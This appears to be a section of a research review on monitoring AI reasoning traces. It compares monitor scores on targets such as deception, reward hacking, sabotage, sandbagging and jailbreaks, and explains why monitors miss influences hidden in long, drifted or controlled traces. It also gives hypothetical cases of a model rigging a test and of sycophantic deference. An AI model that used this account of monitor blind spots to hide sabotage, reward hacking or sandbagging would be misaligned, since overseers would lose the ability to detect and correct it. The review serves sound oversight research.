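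In the simple version, the prompt might say that an airline's parent company had committed wage theft. In the harder version, the model had to link the airline to wage theft using facts scattered through the prompt. For example, the airline operates under another company's licence, that company contracts its ground handling to a third firm, and the third firm was fined for withholding overtime pay. The actual chains had 6 links for most models and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Duzan and Cooper Stickland confirmed that the models could not reliably make the connection without written reasoning.

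The monitor, which was based on GPT-5 and knew which detail to look for, caught the influence in 12% of changed choices in the simple version and 51% in the harder one. For Opus, the rate rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini it rose only from 31% to 33%. This is good evidence that the necessity argument is partly right, provided the model needs the trace to process the target itself. But the monitor missed the influence in about half of the changed choices in the harder version. The rates measure only sensitivity, so they don't show whether false alarms increased.

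The strongest models had to reason in writing only for much longer chains. As models improve, an influence that once took several sentences may fit into a single forward pass. The behaviour would then drop to a lower level of necessity but remain just as harmful.

Necessity can't be the whole explanation either, because some influences are easy to detect without it. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland had models choose a software library for a coding task, simple details such as a colleague's preference or an ethical concern changed many of the choices. The monitor caught 93% of these changes, compared with 16% for everyday choices. Both targets are influences, so the kind of target isn't enough to predict how well a monitor will do.

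### One monitor and eleven targets

Yan and colleagues' OwlSight makes it possible to compare a wider range of targets. The table shows its scores (again 100 times sensitivity times specificity) with narrow descriptions of seven of its eleven targets, alongside the scores of three general-purpose models.

| Target | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok-4.6 | Qwen3.8-Flash | OwlSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning method | 53.79 | 48.16 | 65.63 | 65.53 |
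| Use of a skill | 60.46 | 70.05 | 69.79 | 75.89 |
| Deception | 41.06 | 64.70 | 59.22 | 48.71 |
| Reward hacking | 11.42 | 34.36 | 40.63 | 18.04 |
| Sabotage | 44.58 | 95.18 | 91.57 | 85.54 |
| Sandbagging | 92.33 | 93.23 | 95.62 | 96.79 |
| Jailbreaks | 90.93 | 77.95 | 67.29 | 93.01 |

OwlSight's scores range from 18.04 for reward hacking to 96.79 for sandbagging. A developer could learn very little about either from the average over all eleven targets, which is 69.57. The best monitor also varies by target. Grok leads on sabotage but is well behind OwlSight on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

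The rows differ in more than their targets because most of the traces come from different tasks. Yan and colleagues therefore also kept individual traces fixed and swapped a target that was present for another one. OwlSight gave the correct target the higher score in at least 94% of pairs in each of five categories. But for sabotage, the wrong target still averaged 0.831 out of 1, against 1.000 for the right one, so a monitor can rank the two correctly almost every time and still flag both.

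The result also depends on how the researchers labelled the traces. For six of the eleven categories, including deception and sabotage, the labels come from reading the trace. If a model sabotaged a task without leaving any sign in its trace, the labeller would probably record no sabotage, and a monitor that also found none would be scored as correct. Scores for those categories mostly measure whether the monitor and the labeller agree about the same text. The sandbagging labels are more informative because they come from the model's behaviour under controlled conditions.

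Even so, a monitor that scores high on sandbagging may catch only sandbagging that is produced in one way. On a sandbagging test from OpenAI's benchmark, which uses questions about hazardous knowledge, OwlSight scored 53.28. Luna fell from 92.33 to 29.54, and Grok and Qwen also lost more than 40 points each. The two tests are scored somewhat differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But three of the four monitors had no special training on Yan and colleagues' tasks, so overfitting to those tasks can't explain why all four did so much worse.

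*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scores the same trained models on different targets, using a scale from 0 to 1. On one task, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, a Nemotron model scored 0.08 on a target labelled "intervention" and 0.31 on one labelled "reward intent". The intervention score varied by about 0.11 between training runs. The smaller of two GPT-OSS models scored about the same on both targets, 0.31 and 0.30. With the weaker GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor, no model scored above 0.05 on either target. The choice of target therefore made a large difference for one model, but only with the stronger monitor.

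### Does control over the trace make every target harder to detect?

*Controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace. Researchers treat it as a warning sign because a model that controls its trace could leave out whatever the monitor is meant to detect. If that were a general problem, more controllable models should score lower on every target.

Van Deventer and colleagues checked this with twelve models and eight instructions. Six instructions told the model to add something, such as a number before each sentence, or to change its style, for instance by writing in capitals. The other two told it to leave out a particular word or first-person expressions. The researchers then correlated compliance with monitorability on six tests from OpenAI's benchmark.

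| Target | Kind | Instructions to add or restyle | Instructions to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems used in a physics solution | Process | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 and −0.37 |
| Effect of a hint on a science question | Influence | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 and −0.13 |
| Effect of a suggestion on a moral judgement | Influence | All positive | Both positive |
| Effect of an incentive to sandbag | Influence | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
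| Effect of stored facts about the user on advice | Influence | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
| Misleading answer about a missing image | Outcome | Mixed | Weakly negative |

The correlations clearly don't fit a general rule that more control means less monitorability, but they are too uncertain to establish a different pattern for each target. With twelve models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither of the negative correlations for physics is. The table summarises 48 correlations, so a few should reach that level by chance. Most models scored near the top on the physics and advice tests and near the bottom on moral judgements, which makes their rankings unreliable.

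A low controllability score may mean that a model has trouble starting its trace differently, which has little to do with whether it could omit a plan to cheat halfway through. Two of the models that Van Deventer and colleagues studied began almost every trace with "Okay", even when this broke the instruction. When the researchers banned "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, the average compliance of Qwen3-32B rose from 0.078 to 0.254.

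### Do results on harmless targets carry over to harmful ones?

Much of the evidence about targets comes from harmless stand-ins for the behaviour developers want to catch. Bürger and colleagues used diagnoses and Olympic sports, and they list *MonitorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Sun and colleagues, among studies of process targets on benign tasks. Such tasks are safe to run and often have a known right answer, but a developer wants to know whether a monitor that recognises a theorem will also recognise sabotage.

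In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues give a reason to expect uneven results. Training shapes a trace to help the model produce a good answer, but the monitor uses it for another purpose. They compare this with earlier research on image models, where what a network learned for one of 26 visual tasks helped much more with some of the other tasks than with others.

Yan and colleagues' scores show the same unevenness in monitors. For the four monitors in the table above, scores on a harmless target predict scores on sabotage fairly well but scores on reward hacking poorly. Luna is the weakest at recognising both the use of a skill and sabotage, and the other three do well on both. OwlSight, however, scores highest of the four on the harmless target but less than half as much as Qwen on reward hacking. Four monitors are too few for a firm conclusion, and the labels for sabotage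 and the use of a skill both come from reading traces, which may make those two results look more alike.

Harmful targets can look easier to detect in current tests because many of these tests instruct the model to misbehave and conceal it. Without such instructions they might be harder to detect, since a model has a reason to hide them. Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured the effect of these instructions by presenting the same details in two ways. When a detail was a passing remark, the monitor caught 16% of the everyday choices it changed. When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so, the monitor caught 62%, because the instruction tended to appear in the trace. A high score on scripted sabotage may therefore come partly from the model repeating its instructions, which a model that sabotaged a task for its own reasons would not have.

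A developer can also lower detection without meaning to. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an instruction to base the analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, as a company might do to reduce bias. The passing remarks changed the models' choices almost as often as before, but the monitor now caught only 5% of the changes.

There is some evidence that monitorability can improve for harmful targets without training on labels for them. Anwar and colleagues applied their information reward, which encourages traces that help predict the output, to a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. Monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the model's response would be safe. With a Qwen3.5 model as the monitor, balanced accuracy rose from 63.8–68.1% to 69.8–74.6%, depending on the set. After training, fewer of the partial traces contained a plan to comply with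 a harmful request that the model then didn't carry out, so the monitor had less misleading evidence. But they trained a separate model on each set of harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that training on harmless tasks would have the same benefit.

Necessity levels might eventually allow better predictions. If researchers knew that a certain kind of sabotage required Level 3.*m* reasoning, they could look at how monitors perform on harmless targets at that level, instead of relying on an average over easier ones. Bürger and colleagues leave measuring dangerous behaviours to future work. Their experiments on harmless tasks alone took about 5,000 GPU-hours, for four models with at most 31 billion parameters.

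## Why can a monitor fail on a faithful trace?

Many of the misses described so far happened because the trace left something out. But a monitor can also fail when the trace accurately records the model's reasoning and includes the step that matters.

### Four ways to misread an accurate record

The monitor may lack subject knowledge. Suppose a model that books freight writes, "Loose lithium-ion batteries, so enter UN3481 and they can go on the passenger flight." UN3481 is the code for batteries packed with equipment or inside it. Loose ones are UN3480, which airlines may not carry as cargo on passenger flights. The model has openly written a false declaration, but a monitor that doesn't know the codes will take it for routine paperwork.

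A monitor may also be unable to follow the notation or the language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that METR found in an evaluation. It includes the sentence "Ear illusions" shortly before the model moves on to its final code. The words may have been useful to the model, but an outsider can't tell what they mean.

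A monitor can miss the relevant step in a long trace. If the shipping task takes 4,000 lines of tariff arithmetic, "return 31 for that input" might appear once, on line 2,700. Any monitor would understand that line if shown it alone, but one that skims the trace or receives only the first part will miss it.

Finally, a monitor may accept a plausible but false argument. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". Qwen answered Amanda Kessel, describing her in its trace as a fan with a connection to the band, but the correct answer is Lisa Stelly. The trace could be a faithful account of how Qwen reached its answer, and weak judges found it convincing.

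Tu and colleagues had ten models judge answers to 500 factual questions, with and without the reasoning behind them. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also read the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it read the reasoning. It accepted far fewer wrong answers but became too strict, rejecting 44% of the correct ones, up from 9%.

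Even the strong judges were more likely to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable writer than Qwen3-8B. The judges also responded to style. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly all of the judges became more likely to reject the answer. (The study did not measure whether any of the traces were faithful.)

### A jury with the answer in front of it

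Li and colleagues tested both sides of the problem on the same 200 code-analysis tasks, which they gave to the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B. Each task was to determine whether a piece of code had a security vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

One test for signs of faithfulness used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The traces were fed back into the model, and the probes were trained to detect whether a trace identified a vulnerability, followed the data through the code or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem, because the model was rereading the text at the time and a classifier that used only the words did about as well.

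Li and colleagues therefore also tried *ablation*, removing information from a network to see what depends on it. They replaced the part of the activations that the vulnerability probe relied on with its average value, and did the same along five random directions for comparison. Ablating the probe's direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for the random directions (p = 0.051). In 13 of the 27 cases where the model had originally identified a vulnerability, it no longer did so after the ablation (p = 0.034).

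This evidence is borderline. The first result just misses the usual 5% threshold, and the second would miss it too after a correction for running two tests. The researchers could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs, so the number of changed verdicts is also uncertain. The ablations support but don't settle the claim that the traces reflect the model's computation, and even a clear result would have covered only one step of the reasoning.

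The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. Each model was given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury voted on each part of the analysis, and a fixed rule turned the votes into a label of correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 held-out analyses, the jury's label matched the human label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

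The jury also fell short of this baseline on analyses by two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B. The table gives the combined results for all three models.

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partly correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partly correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It also gave that label to 18 correct ones, so most of its "incorrect" labels were wrong.

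The jury does better if it only has to separate correct analyses from flawed ones. It flagged 59 of the 69 flawed analyses and left 58 of the 102 correct ones unflagged, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Li and colleagues deliberately over-represented monitor errors in the test set, so the jury would probably do better on ordinary cases. The jury extracted some information from the material, but it was very poor at judging how serious a flaw was.

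Unfaithful traces can't explain this failure, because the jury had to decide whether an analysis was right, not whether it matched the model's computation. It had the code and the reference answer to check against. A second expert given the same material for DeepSeek-14B's analyses agreed moderately well with the original human labels (kappa 0.56), while the jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. When Li and colleagues tried stricter instructions that required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it went to the other extreme and labelled almost no analysis correct.

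One of DeepSeek-14B's mistakes concerned a C program. In C, a null character (a byte with the value zero) marks the end of a string. The program measures a string with strlen, sets aside enough memory for two copies and a final null character, then makes the copies with strcpy and strcat. DeepSeek-14B argued that a null character in the middle of the input would make strlen stop early, so the program would set aside too little memory and the copies would run past the end of it.

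The first half of this is true, but strcpy and strcat stop at the same null character. If the input is "cat", a null character and then "dog", strlen returns 3 and the program sets aside 7 bytes. The two functions each copy only "cat", so the result, "catcat" and its final null character, takes exactly 7 bytes. The jury unanimously accepted the model's analysis, but both human experts rejected it.

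GPT-5.4 can almost certainly explain where strlen stops, so the jurors probably had the knowledge but failed to apply it to a fluent argument. Li and colleagues present the case as a monitor error and don't claim it demonstrates faithful reasoning.

### Weak readers of strong models' traces

Developers often want to use a cheaper, weaker model to monitor a stronger one. Roytburg and colleagues based their ranking of traces by usefulness on 84,396 traces from 12 models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The two main models they used to read the traces were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

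More accurate models tended to write traces less useful to these readers (a correlation of −0.39). This trade-off isn't inevitable, because Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Longer traces were generally more useful (a correlation of 0.68), perhaps because they spell out steps that a weak reader couldn't supply itself, though length can also bury an important step.

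The researchers then asked weak monitors whether traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained the models' own errors, from problems that most of the models had failed. In the others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion. The scores below are F1 scores for mathematics. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

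| Model that wrote the traces | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.832 | 0.470 |

GPT-OSS-120B was much harder to check when it had made the errors itself. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.630 on natural errors. Differences in problem difficulty may explain some of these gaps, so Roytburg and colleagues also used planted errors.

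On the science questions with planted errors, the correlation between a trace's usefulness and the reliability of a monitor's flags was 0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after the researchers accounted for length. They attribute this to a "domain competence barrier". A weak monitor can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but it can catch a misstatement about what an enzyme does only if it already has the correct information.

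### When the language itself drifts

Subject knowledge doesn't help a reader who misunderstands the words. Sullivan and Koller study *language drift*, in which a model's written reasoning moves away from ordinary human usage. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on grade-school maths, either by reinforcement learning from the final answer alone or by imitation of written solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times, changing only the random seed.

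A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was asked for the cost of grooming a dog, given a price of $100 before a 30% discount. It wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and correctly concluded that the grooming costs $70. A monitor that takes the words literally would flag the first statement as false, because the question never gives a price for the dog, but the model may have meant the cost of the grooming.

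To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller showed three other small models part of a trace without the question and had them guess the answer that the original model went on to give. In a second test, the readers were sibling runs with the same starting model and training method as the original model but a different seed. Sullivan and Koller call this "self-legibility", although no model reads its own traces. The table adds up the results over all the partial traces, and a negative number means that traces were harder to follow with reinforcement learning than with imitation.

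| Model | Outside readers | Sibling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning made traces harder to follow even for siblings. Sullivan and Koller infer that the language of the traces drifted differently in each run, so a monitor trained the same way as the writer may still have trouble following its traces. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for the outside readers, because the siblings changed along with the writers, and reinforcement learning may have made them worse readers. However, the pattern persisted when the researchers compared runs with similar accuracy.

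In a separate check of how the models used their own traces, Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with one of similar length that the same model had written for a different question. The probability of the model's original answer fell in every case, typically by around 0.6 for the reinforcement-trained Llama runs. These models clearly relied on what their traces contained, including traces that other readers found harder to follow. But the models also had the question, which the outside readers didn't, so the results don't show how much better a model understands its own traces than another reader does.

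Qwen was the exception, with almost no extra drift for outside readers. It could already solve many of the problems before training and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. They tested this on only one dataset with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

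Sullivan and Koller also prove that training on final answers doesn't limit drift but imitation does, and that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. The cap on reward doesn't establish that readable traces must reduce performance, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces. As they acknowledge, a model that becomes certain of the best answer stops giving other answers that people sometimes give, and this counts as drift even if its traces stay the same.

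### When the stated derivation is wrong

Readers can also wrongly assume that a trace which helped produce a correct answer is a correct argument for it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school maths problems. A program can check every step of a solution against the quantities that step should use. The researchers trained small models only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems.

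At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23 operations. Just over half of these 750 traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because they didn't fit the problem, usually with a step that used the wrong quantity. A monitor that saw the trace without the problem could not have caught these errors.

Some errors of this kind are harmless. In one problem, a manatee's organ count is its number of salivary glands plus another quantity. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh happens to have 21 manatees, so a trace that adds the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of glands would still reach the right total.

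Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of sentences and left the rest intact. The models learned to write similarly damaged traces, none of which was valid. Yet they solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without writing a trace.

A model trained on traces from unrelated problems with the same number of operations solved only 19%, so the benefit can't come merely from having more tokens to compute with. Either the values in the jumbled part of the partly scrambled traces or the intact sentences after it must have helped.

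Whether such a trace is faithful depends on what happened inside the model. If the model added the number of manatees and got the total from that addition, the trace faithfully records a bad derivation. If it used the number of salivary glands internally but wrote down the wrong name, that step is unfaithful. A scrambled block states nothing that the activations could encode, so under Li and colleagues' definition it can be useful to the model without being faithful or unfaithful.

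The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. But a trace can be faithful even if its argument is wrong. A monitor that looks for false steps should flag the manatee trace even if it is faithful, while one that looks for wrong answers should not.

### Will stronger monitors remove these failures?

One objection is that most of these monitors were weak or are now out of date. The jury didn't include any of the latest models, and Li and colleagues expect newer ones such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors. Yeadon and colleagues' tests of physics monitors also showed that a better monitor can get much more out of the same text.

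Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, provides a way to work out which failures a stronger monitor could remove. A monitor's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy has three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = irreducible + knowledge + utilisation

The irreducible part exists because runs with and without the target can produce the same text. Even an ideal reader's balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the texts from the two kinds of run. TV is 0 if both kinds produce each text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. The knowledge part is the loss that occurs when the texts differ but the reader doesn't know enough to use the difference, as with the battery codes or a private notation. The utilisation part is the loss that occurs when the reader fails to use what it knows, as probably happened with the null character.

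More capable monitors should reduce the part of the failure that comes from the monitor's lack of knowledge, but not the irreducible part. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports both outcomes. On coding tasks, some traces contained a draft of the solution, which a stronger monitor could check. On a task where models exploited a bias based on which model had written an answer, the traces rarely mentioned the bias, and the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weaker one.

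Utilisation may depend less on capability. Xu tested nine models as monitors on conversations in which an assistant might have revealed another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but the models' average balanced accuracy was only about 60%, and Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

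This is more a warning about instructions than a limit on monitors. The strongest models in Xu's test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are far behind current ones, and a test of nine models can detect only a large effect of capability. The models also read requests and responses, not reasoning traces. More recent results from Yeadon and colleagues point to a similar weakness, since a false reference answer misled even their best monitors.

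Li and colleagues also tried a more varied jury of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It separated correct analyses from the rest with an accuracy of 0.71 for DeepSeek-14B and 0.81 for QwQ-32B, against baselines of 0.53 and 0.65, but its exact accuracy still didn't beat the baseline for either model. The comparison was exploratory, and Gemini returned usable votes for only about a quarter to a third of the analyses, so it is hard to say how much the variety helped.

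The monitored models are also improving, so a monitor that can follow today's traces may struggle with a later model that skips more steps or argues more persuasively. Using the strongest available model to monitor every trace would help, but it would lose much of the savings that make weak monitors attractive.

Stronger monitors are also harder to evaluate. Li and colleagues point out that once a monitor may be better than human experts, agreement with human labels no longer shows how good it is. If it disagreed with both experts about a vulnerability, it might have made a mistake or found something they missed. They suggest establishing the truth another way, such as by running the exploit that an analysis describes. In the null-character case, a programmer could run the code on "cat" followed by a null character and "dog", and check whether it writes an eighth byte.

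## Why can a monitor succeed on an unfaithful trace?

A monitor can catch a behaviour even when the trace gives a false account of it. Suppose the model in the shipping task takes the number 31 from test 14, then makes up a rule about carriers and writes, "Carriers round up, so return 31 for that input." A monitor looking for rigged tests can still catch this, because it only needs evidence that the function will contain a special case for one input, and the sentence provides it.

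METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, a lower bar than containing everything relevant to a decision. Its experiments suggested that they might contain enough. METR was responding to people who had concluded from studies of unfaithful traces that traces were useless for monitoring. It recommends thinking of the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. Notes on a scratchpad can be revealing even if they explain the result poorly.

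### What a misleading trace can reveal

The rule about carriers helps the monitor because a justification has to fit the output it justifies. A model defending a charge of 31 will usually mention 31, whatever reason it gives.

A trace can also mention the decisive fact but misrepresent its role. In the chemistry trace from Young's comparison of classifiers, the model noted that a professor had suggested answer B, then presented B as the result of its own analysis. If the professor's opinion determined the answer, the trace is unfaithful about why the model chose B. But a monitor for outside influence can still detect that the model noticed the suggestion and chose the same answer.

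A monitor can sometimes succeed on an unfaithful trace because the reasoning and the answer don't match. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes a question about diabetes and urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, arguing that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow. In its visible answer, the model chose option D, which the prompt had hinted at, and justified it with an explanation about diluted urine that appears nowhere in the reasoning. A monitor that reads both can detect that the reasoning doesn't support the answer, even if it can't tell what led the model to that answer.

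A monitor that knows the subject may notice that the stated reason can't support the answer. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B about a passage in which Pope Urban II discusses Jerusalem. The model correctly related it to pilgrimages, but switched to "the reconstruction of trade routes" when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Anyone who knows about the Crusades would be suspicious of an argument for trade routes, however sincere it sounded. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that this kind of knowledge can be enough. Their monitors scored above 0.96 on hints that pointed to wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, often just by checking whether the model had answered correctly.

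Finally, the style or structure of a trace can be informative regardless of its content. Ivanova and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether people in moral anecdotes from Reddit were in the wrong, sometimes after the user had expressed an opinion. In one trace, the model never mentions the user's opinion, but it goes back and forth, describes itself as "a bit torn" and ends up agreeing with the user.

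No single run can be proved sycophantic, but an anecdote is labelled sycophantic if the user's opinion raised the rate of agreement by more than 30 percentage points from below 15%. By the excess-fraction formula, the opinion must have influenced at least two thirds of the agreeing answers. The model was generally less certain while reasoning about these anecdotes, and a measure of its uncertainty alone scored 0.83 at telling them apart from the others. A monitor that detects hesitation could therefore catch many sycophantic answers without finding any reference to the user.

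*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) uses the organisation of the text, such as how repetitive it is, to detect reasoning failures. It claims only that this organisation is informative, however it relates to the model's computation. Some of these signs may not transfer between models. When the researchers compared models within the same family, repetition and entropy still had an effect, but length and verification did not.

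All these clues are better for raising suspicion than for removing it. A contradiction in a trace is a reason to check the answer, but a trace with no visible problems may simply be a convincing justification. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which documents rare misleading traces on ordinary prompts, similarly concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

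### A perfect score with faithfulness unverified

In a study by Li and colleagues, the monitor made no mistakes, yet the researchers couldn't say whether the traces were faithful. They gave 398 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-14B, with and without a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. With the statement, the model chose the professor's answer 112 times. In 48 of these cases, it had answered correctly without the statement, so the professor's opinion plausibly caused the switch.

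The monitor, GPT-5.4, received the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It judged 11 cases in which the model had switched its answer and 11 in which it had kept the correct answer despite the professor. It classified all 22 correctly (95% interval from 84.6% to 100%). Li and colleagues had selected the cases based on how each case responded to an earlier experiment on the model's activations, so the sample wasn't random.

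In a slightly larger set that included these cases, 73% of the traces (22 of 30) explicitly mentioned the professor. Only 9 of the 30 came from cases where the model had switched, so a monitor that flagged every mention would have raised false alarms on at least 13 of the 21 traces from unchanged cases.

Li and colleagues used *activation patching* to study how the professor's opinion affected the model internally. They copied activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer returned. Suppose the correct answer leads the professor's by 4 points without the opinion and trails it by 2 with the opinion. If patching brings the lead to 1, it has restored 3 of the 6 lost points, or 0.5. If a part of the network carried the professor's influence, patching it should restore more of the preference when the model had switched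 than when it hadn't.

None of seven such tests isolated a compact mechanism. A scan across six layers and 24 token positions found some promising places, but the difference reversed when the researchers patched those places together, and again in a held-out test. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed a compact mechanism. The measure is also imperfect, because it cuts off scores below 0 or above 1 and the size of the lost lead varies between cases.

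The researchers found no mechanism, so we don't know whether the traces were faithful. A model that writes "the professor says C, so I'll go with C" may be describing its reasoning accurately, even if nobody can find where in the network that reasoning happens. If the researchers had found a mechanism, they could have altered it and tested whether the traces' references to the professor matched his actual influence. Traces that don't mention him don't prove unfaithfulness either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests to incomplete traces.

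### Did the trace contribute anything?

Li and colleagues point out that a much simpler rule, based only on the final answer and not the trace, also gets all 22 cases right. The final answer was the professor's in every changed case and the correct one in every control. GPT-5.4 could easily have used this rule, since it had the correct answer and its instructions listed agreement with a wrong option from the prompt as a sign of influence.

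The objection defeats any claim that this study demonstrates the value of traces. It doesn't show that the traces were useless, because the answer and the trace can each be enough on their own. If a monitor of the shipping task catches 8 of 10 rigged functions from the code alone and 8 from the trace alone, removing either one may make no difference. A researcher has to withhold the answer to see what the trace contains, and run the same monitor on the answer with and without the trace to see what the trace adds. If the monitor catches 6 rigged functions from the code and 8 from the code and trace together, with no more false alarms, the 2 extra catches are due to the trace.

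The answer-only rule also works only because the professor was always wrong. In real use, an expert is often right, and a model may agree with her after working the problem out. Ivanova and colleagues therefore changed their test so that the professor endorsed the correct answer. A model that deferred and one that reasoned independently would then give the same reply, so the monitor would need something other than the answer to tell them apart.

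GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 (sensitivity times specificity) on this version without any examples. Its score fell to 0.46 on questions about everyday physical tasks, which were unlike the questions used to set up the methods. Both scores are well above 0.25, the most that random flagging can reach, so the traces probably helped.

Some of the success may still come from the questions, because Ivanova and colleagues assigned labels partly by how often the professor changed the model's answers to each question. In their pool of exam questions, he changed many answers on hard science and medical questions and almost none on easier ones. A monitor could do fairly well by guessing that a model struggling with a hard question had deferred. (Their account describes the questions inconsistently, in some places as exam questions and in others as moral dilemmas, so it's hard to tell how much this matters.)

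### An early result that looked better than it was

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, reported that monitors could catch models giving plausible but untrue justifications. They tested six open-weight models with eight kinds of misleading cue. In their main example, the prompt included grading code that accepted only one answer. The model's reasoning openly relied on the code, but its response defended the same answer on other grounds, and the monitor flagged the case.

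The monitor seemed to miss few influenced answers. Unflagged answers that followed a cue averaged 1.2% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the model. But the monitor also appeared to flag many responses in which the model had kept its original answer, and these made up 31% to 59% of all responses.

However, both figures are products of two overall rates, not counts of cases. Yang and colleagues calculated the escape rate by multiplying the share of all responses that the monitor left unflagged by the share of all answers that followed a cue. For Qwen3-14B the result was 2.28%. If about 20% of answers followed a cue, as they report for larger models, the monitor must have left about 11% of responses unflagged and flagged the other 89%. A monitor that flagged 89% of responses at random would have had the same escape rate, so the low rate is no evidence that the monitor could tell influenced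 answers from the rest.

The examples of false alarms suggest that the monitor often couldn't tell whether a model had relied on a cue or only considered it. In one trace, the model noticed that some metadata gave the answer as C, decided that the metadata might be wrong and stuck with its own answer, B. A monitor flagged this as reliance on the metadata.

Yang and colleagues recognised that monitors were oversensitive. They had monitors write structured reports with quoted evidence, and trained a small model on pairs of good and bad reports. But they scored the result with a combination of the same two products. Later work, such as OwlSight by Yan and colleagues and the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, avoids this problem by multiplying sensitivity by specificity.

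### Reasoning text and answer text

In Yang and colleagues' main example, whether a monitor succeeds also depends on what it reads. The response gave an untrue justification, but the reasoning before it mentioned the grading code. A monitor limited to the response would have had to recognise that the justification was untrue, while one with access to the reasoning could read about the code there.

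Young's second study measures how often this happens across 10,506 cases in which twelve open-weight models followed a misleading hint. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint words in the reasoning | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
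| No hint words in the reasoning | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Searching only the answers would find hint words in 32.8% of cases, and searching only the reasoning would find them in 87.8%. Searching both would find them in 88.2%, so the answers add almost nothing.

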